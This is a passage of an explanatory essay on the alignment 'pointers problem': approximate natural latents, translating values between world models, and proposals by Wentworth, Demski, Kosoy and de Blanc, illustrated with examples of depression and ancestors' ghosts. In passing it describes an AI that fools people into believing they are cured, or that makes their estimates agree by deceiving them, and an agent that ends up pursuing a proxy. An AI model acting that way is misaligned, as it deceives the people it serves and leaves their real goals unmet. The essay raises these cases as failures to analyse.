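Real variables satisfy the conditions only approximately. Suppose one can work out Alice's latent from either part of the world with at most ε_red bits of uncertainty, and Bob's latent satisfies mediation with an error of at most ε_med bits. Someone who knows Bob's latent then has at most

ε_med + 2ε_red

bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Given the second batch, an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty remains about the majority in the first, mostly because of coins that are nearly fair. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero, and the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

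A guarantee in bits can be useless for an objective that depends on rare events. If an animal suffers severely on one check in a thousand, a variable that records severe suffering has an entropy of only 0.011 bits. A translation that always returned "no severe suffering" would be well within a limit of 0.12 bits. Someone who cares about rare states needs to check the translation in those states, as with the error bounds for learned coordinates.

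Exact natural latents are also rare. Two observations X₁ and X₂ have one if and only if they are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them, meaning a quantity f₁(X₁) that always equals f₂(X₂). If X₁ and X₂ are already independent, a constant meets this condition but contains no information. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) shows that a little noise can eliminate an informative natural latent. If X₂ is a perfect copy of a random bit X₁, the bit is a natural latent. If a fresh random bit replaces the copy 1% of the time, X₁ and X₂ still share 0.955 bits of information, but every combination of values is possible, so no informative quantity can be calculated with certainty from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

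Even approximate naturalness has limits. Suppose two cameras watch the same room, and their readings have a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ below 1. According to *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), if a latent fully explains what the readings have in common, at least one camera's reading must be missing at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits of information about the latent that the other's reading would supply. This minimum is 0.46 bits when ρ is 0.9 and approaches half a bit as ρ approaches 1.

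For most objectives this matters little. An extra half bit corresponds to halving the variance of an estimate, so if one camera locates an animal to within 1 millimetre, using both narrows this to about 0.7 millimetres. A utility that varies smoothly with the animal's position would hardly change.

Requiring both models to make the same predictions is more restrictive. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a channel that carries a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated, and each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits, which is small compared with a million, but Alice's natural latent is the entire message, while Bob's is empty.

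Their concepts can reasonably differ, since they disagree completely about whether the channel works. But people usually adopt a new model because it makes different predictions. The theorem's guarantee for an objective applies only if the new model improves other predictions and leaves those about X₁ and X₂ unchanged.

### What the theorem leaves to the designer

The variable someone values may not be a natural latent, which has to be inferable from separate parts of the data. If an animal hides its pain in the morning and shows it in the afternoon, the morning's readings don't determine whether it is in pain. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* predicts that most everyday concepts, such as cars and trees, will need more complicated structures built from several natural latents. Suffering may be at least as complicated.

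Different pairs of observations can also have different natural latents, although all natural latents for any one pair contain the same information. The readings from an animal's pen may provide one for the animal's condition, another for the pen's temperature and another for the feeding schedule. The theorem guarantees that all of these translate, but gives no reason to value one over another. Someone still has to use an anchor or other outside information to specify which variable to value and which of its values is good.

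### Whose beliefs should guide the translation?

The replies to Wentworth's pointers problem differ on how much of the translation an outside procedure can do. The alignment researcher Abram Demski uses depression as an example in a follow-up essay, also called *The Pointers Problem*. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI might understand all these problems in detail but have no variable for depression. If people want it to cure depression, it shouldn't try to convince them that they are cured, and it would do a poor job if it relied on their cruder model.

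Demski's solution is to judge the AI's model from the point of view of the people it is helping. They can believe that someone else, such as an outstanding psychiatrist, estimates depression more accurately than they do. The AI should therefore use models that, according to people's own beliefs, track what they care about. The models should agree with the truth as people conceive it rather than with people's own estimates, because the AI could make those estimates agree by fooling people.

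Demski also argues that an AI should learn a person's prior as well as their utility function. Suppose the AI concludes that the moon is made of blue cheese, and the person doesn't trust this conclusion. Even with a perfect utility function, the AI would make plans that the person has good reason to reject. If the person would trust the AI's model after seeing the evidence for it, an AI that started from the person's prior would come to trust it too, so using that prior loses nothing. Demski thinks the person should also decide how to translate their values into a new model, and that nobody should impose a general method from outside.

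As with the two keepers, an agent that keeps a person's prior doesn't have to separate their beliefs from their values, but it also keeps their mistakes. Demski therefore means the prior that people would endorse on reflection. An agent using that prior has to separate beliefs from values after all, because past choices reflect the beliefs people had when they made them.

Wentworth agrees that a complete solution needs this kind of reflection, but he thinks a general method for finding correspondences between models probably exists. The method would have to report when a variable has no counterpart instead of returning a wrong match. He expects missing counterparts to be rare if most human concepts are natural latents or something similar. He accepts that there is no obviously correct way to handle them.

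De Blanc's procedure lacks this ability because φ must assign every new state to some mixture of old ones. A cut-off could reject mappings with high scores. But the tied mappings in the alarm example have low scores, so the procedure would also have to report an error when several low-scoring mappings disagree about utility.

### One loose model for every hypothesis

Kosoy would avoid translation by fixing a single loose model at the start and defining the reward on its states. The loose model leaves many transition probabilities open, and the agent considers only hypotheses that refine it. Each hypothesis comes with a map from its states to those of the loose model, and its predictions must stay within the limits that the loose model sets. A state in the hypothesis has the same reward as the state it maps to.

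For the corridor, the loose model could have three states: the left end, the right end and in between. Moving right from in between leads either to the right end or to another place in between, and the model allows any probabilities for these two outcomes. Both the four-cell and the five-cell corridor refine this model, so the reward for standing at the right end applies to both without a search for a mapping. If the designer had fixed the exact four-cell model, the agent could never have accepted a fifth cell.

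Kosoy agrees with Demski that an AI should use the prior of the person it is helping. Kosoy says the AI could still do better than the person because it can have different sensors and means of acting, including a computer that lets it consider richer hypotheses.

Kosoy notes that hypotheses with identical predictions remain a problem. Suppose the loose model for the animal allows any alarm rate between 30% and 70% in both states. One hypothesis maps condition A to state 1 and another maps it to state 2. Both refine the loose model and predict the same readings, so no evidence changes their relative probability. Whether the agent treats the animal therefore depends on the prior. A loose model in which the alarm is more frequent in state 1 would rule out one of the hypotheses, but the designer would have to know in advance which state has the more frequent alarm.

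### When the valued thing does not exist

Wentworth's example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy is the hardest test for these proposals. Suppose a person believes that burning incense makes their ancestors' ghosts happy, that the ghosts are unhappy without it, and that the ghosts' mood has no visible effect. A better model has no ghosts and only one state, which stays the same whatever anyone burns.

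De Blanc's procedure maps the new state to an even mixture of happy and unhappy ghosts, because burning incense leads to happy ghosts and not burning it leads to unhappy ones. If happy ghosts have utility 1 and unhappy ghosts 0, the new state has utility 0.5 whether or not anyone burns incense, so the agent will stop burning it if incense costs anything. Stopping may be sensible, but the 0.5 comes from averaging over happy and unhappy ghosts when there are no ghosts. This mapping scores 2.77, compared with 0 for a perfect match, so a cut-off on the score might have caught the failure.

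The outcome under Kosoy's proposal depends on the loose model. If every loose state has either happy or unhappy ghosts, the agent can't believe that there are no ghosts. It can still consider a hypothesis whose states record only whether someone has burned incense, with one state mapped to happy ghosts and the other to unhappy ones. This hypothesis predicts everything correctly, and an agent that accepts it may go on burning incense forever. The designer can prevent this by including a state without ghosts and giving it a reward, but that requires deciding in advance what the absence of ghosts means for the person's values.

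Wentworth's method should report that the ghosts have no counterpart. The agent could then drop them from the utility function and keep the rest, which would work for someone who also cares about many other things.

However, a method that compares only structure and predictions can miss the failure. Suppose people take the calm of visitors to a shrine as a sign that the ghosts are happy, and the new model attributes the calm to the scent of the incense. The old states "happy" and "unhappy" now match the new states "scented" and "unscented" perfectly. If any one visitor's mood is enough to tell which state holds, the ghosts' happiness even meets the conditions for a natural latent. The translation succeeds, and the agent now pursues the scent. Some people might accept this as what they had valued all along, while others would feel that the agent had missed the point, and nothing in the models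 could settle which reaction is right.

This supports Demski's view that translation depends on the person's preferences. If someone wants any ghosts that exist to be happy, the absence of ghosts causes no difficulty. Demski therefore imagines a person whose whole morality, including honesty, hard work and not murdering relatives, rests on pleasing their ancestors' ghosts. After learning that ghosts don't exist, this person might keep the same values without the old justification. They might abandon everything they had justified by ghosts and keep only values such as physical pleasure and beauty. Or they might try to work out which values they would have had anyway.

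The person's current beliefs may predict which of these they would do, but the person may not trust that reaction and want time and help to think it through. Under Demski's proposal, an agent should respect this, but the proposal doesn't specify what counts as a conclusion the person endorses on reflection.

Past behaviour may not help much either. One reply to Demski's essay points out that someone who burns incense for the ghosts may also do it to fit in, or because they like incense. These motives produce the same behaviour as long as the person believes in ghosts, but only the last two are reasons to continue once the belief is gone. An agent that has only watched the person burn incense should therefore ask them before it stops buying incense.
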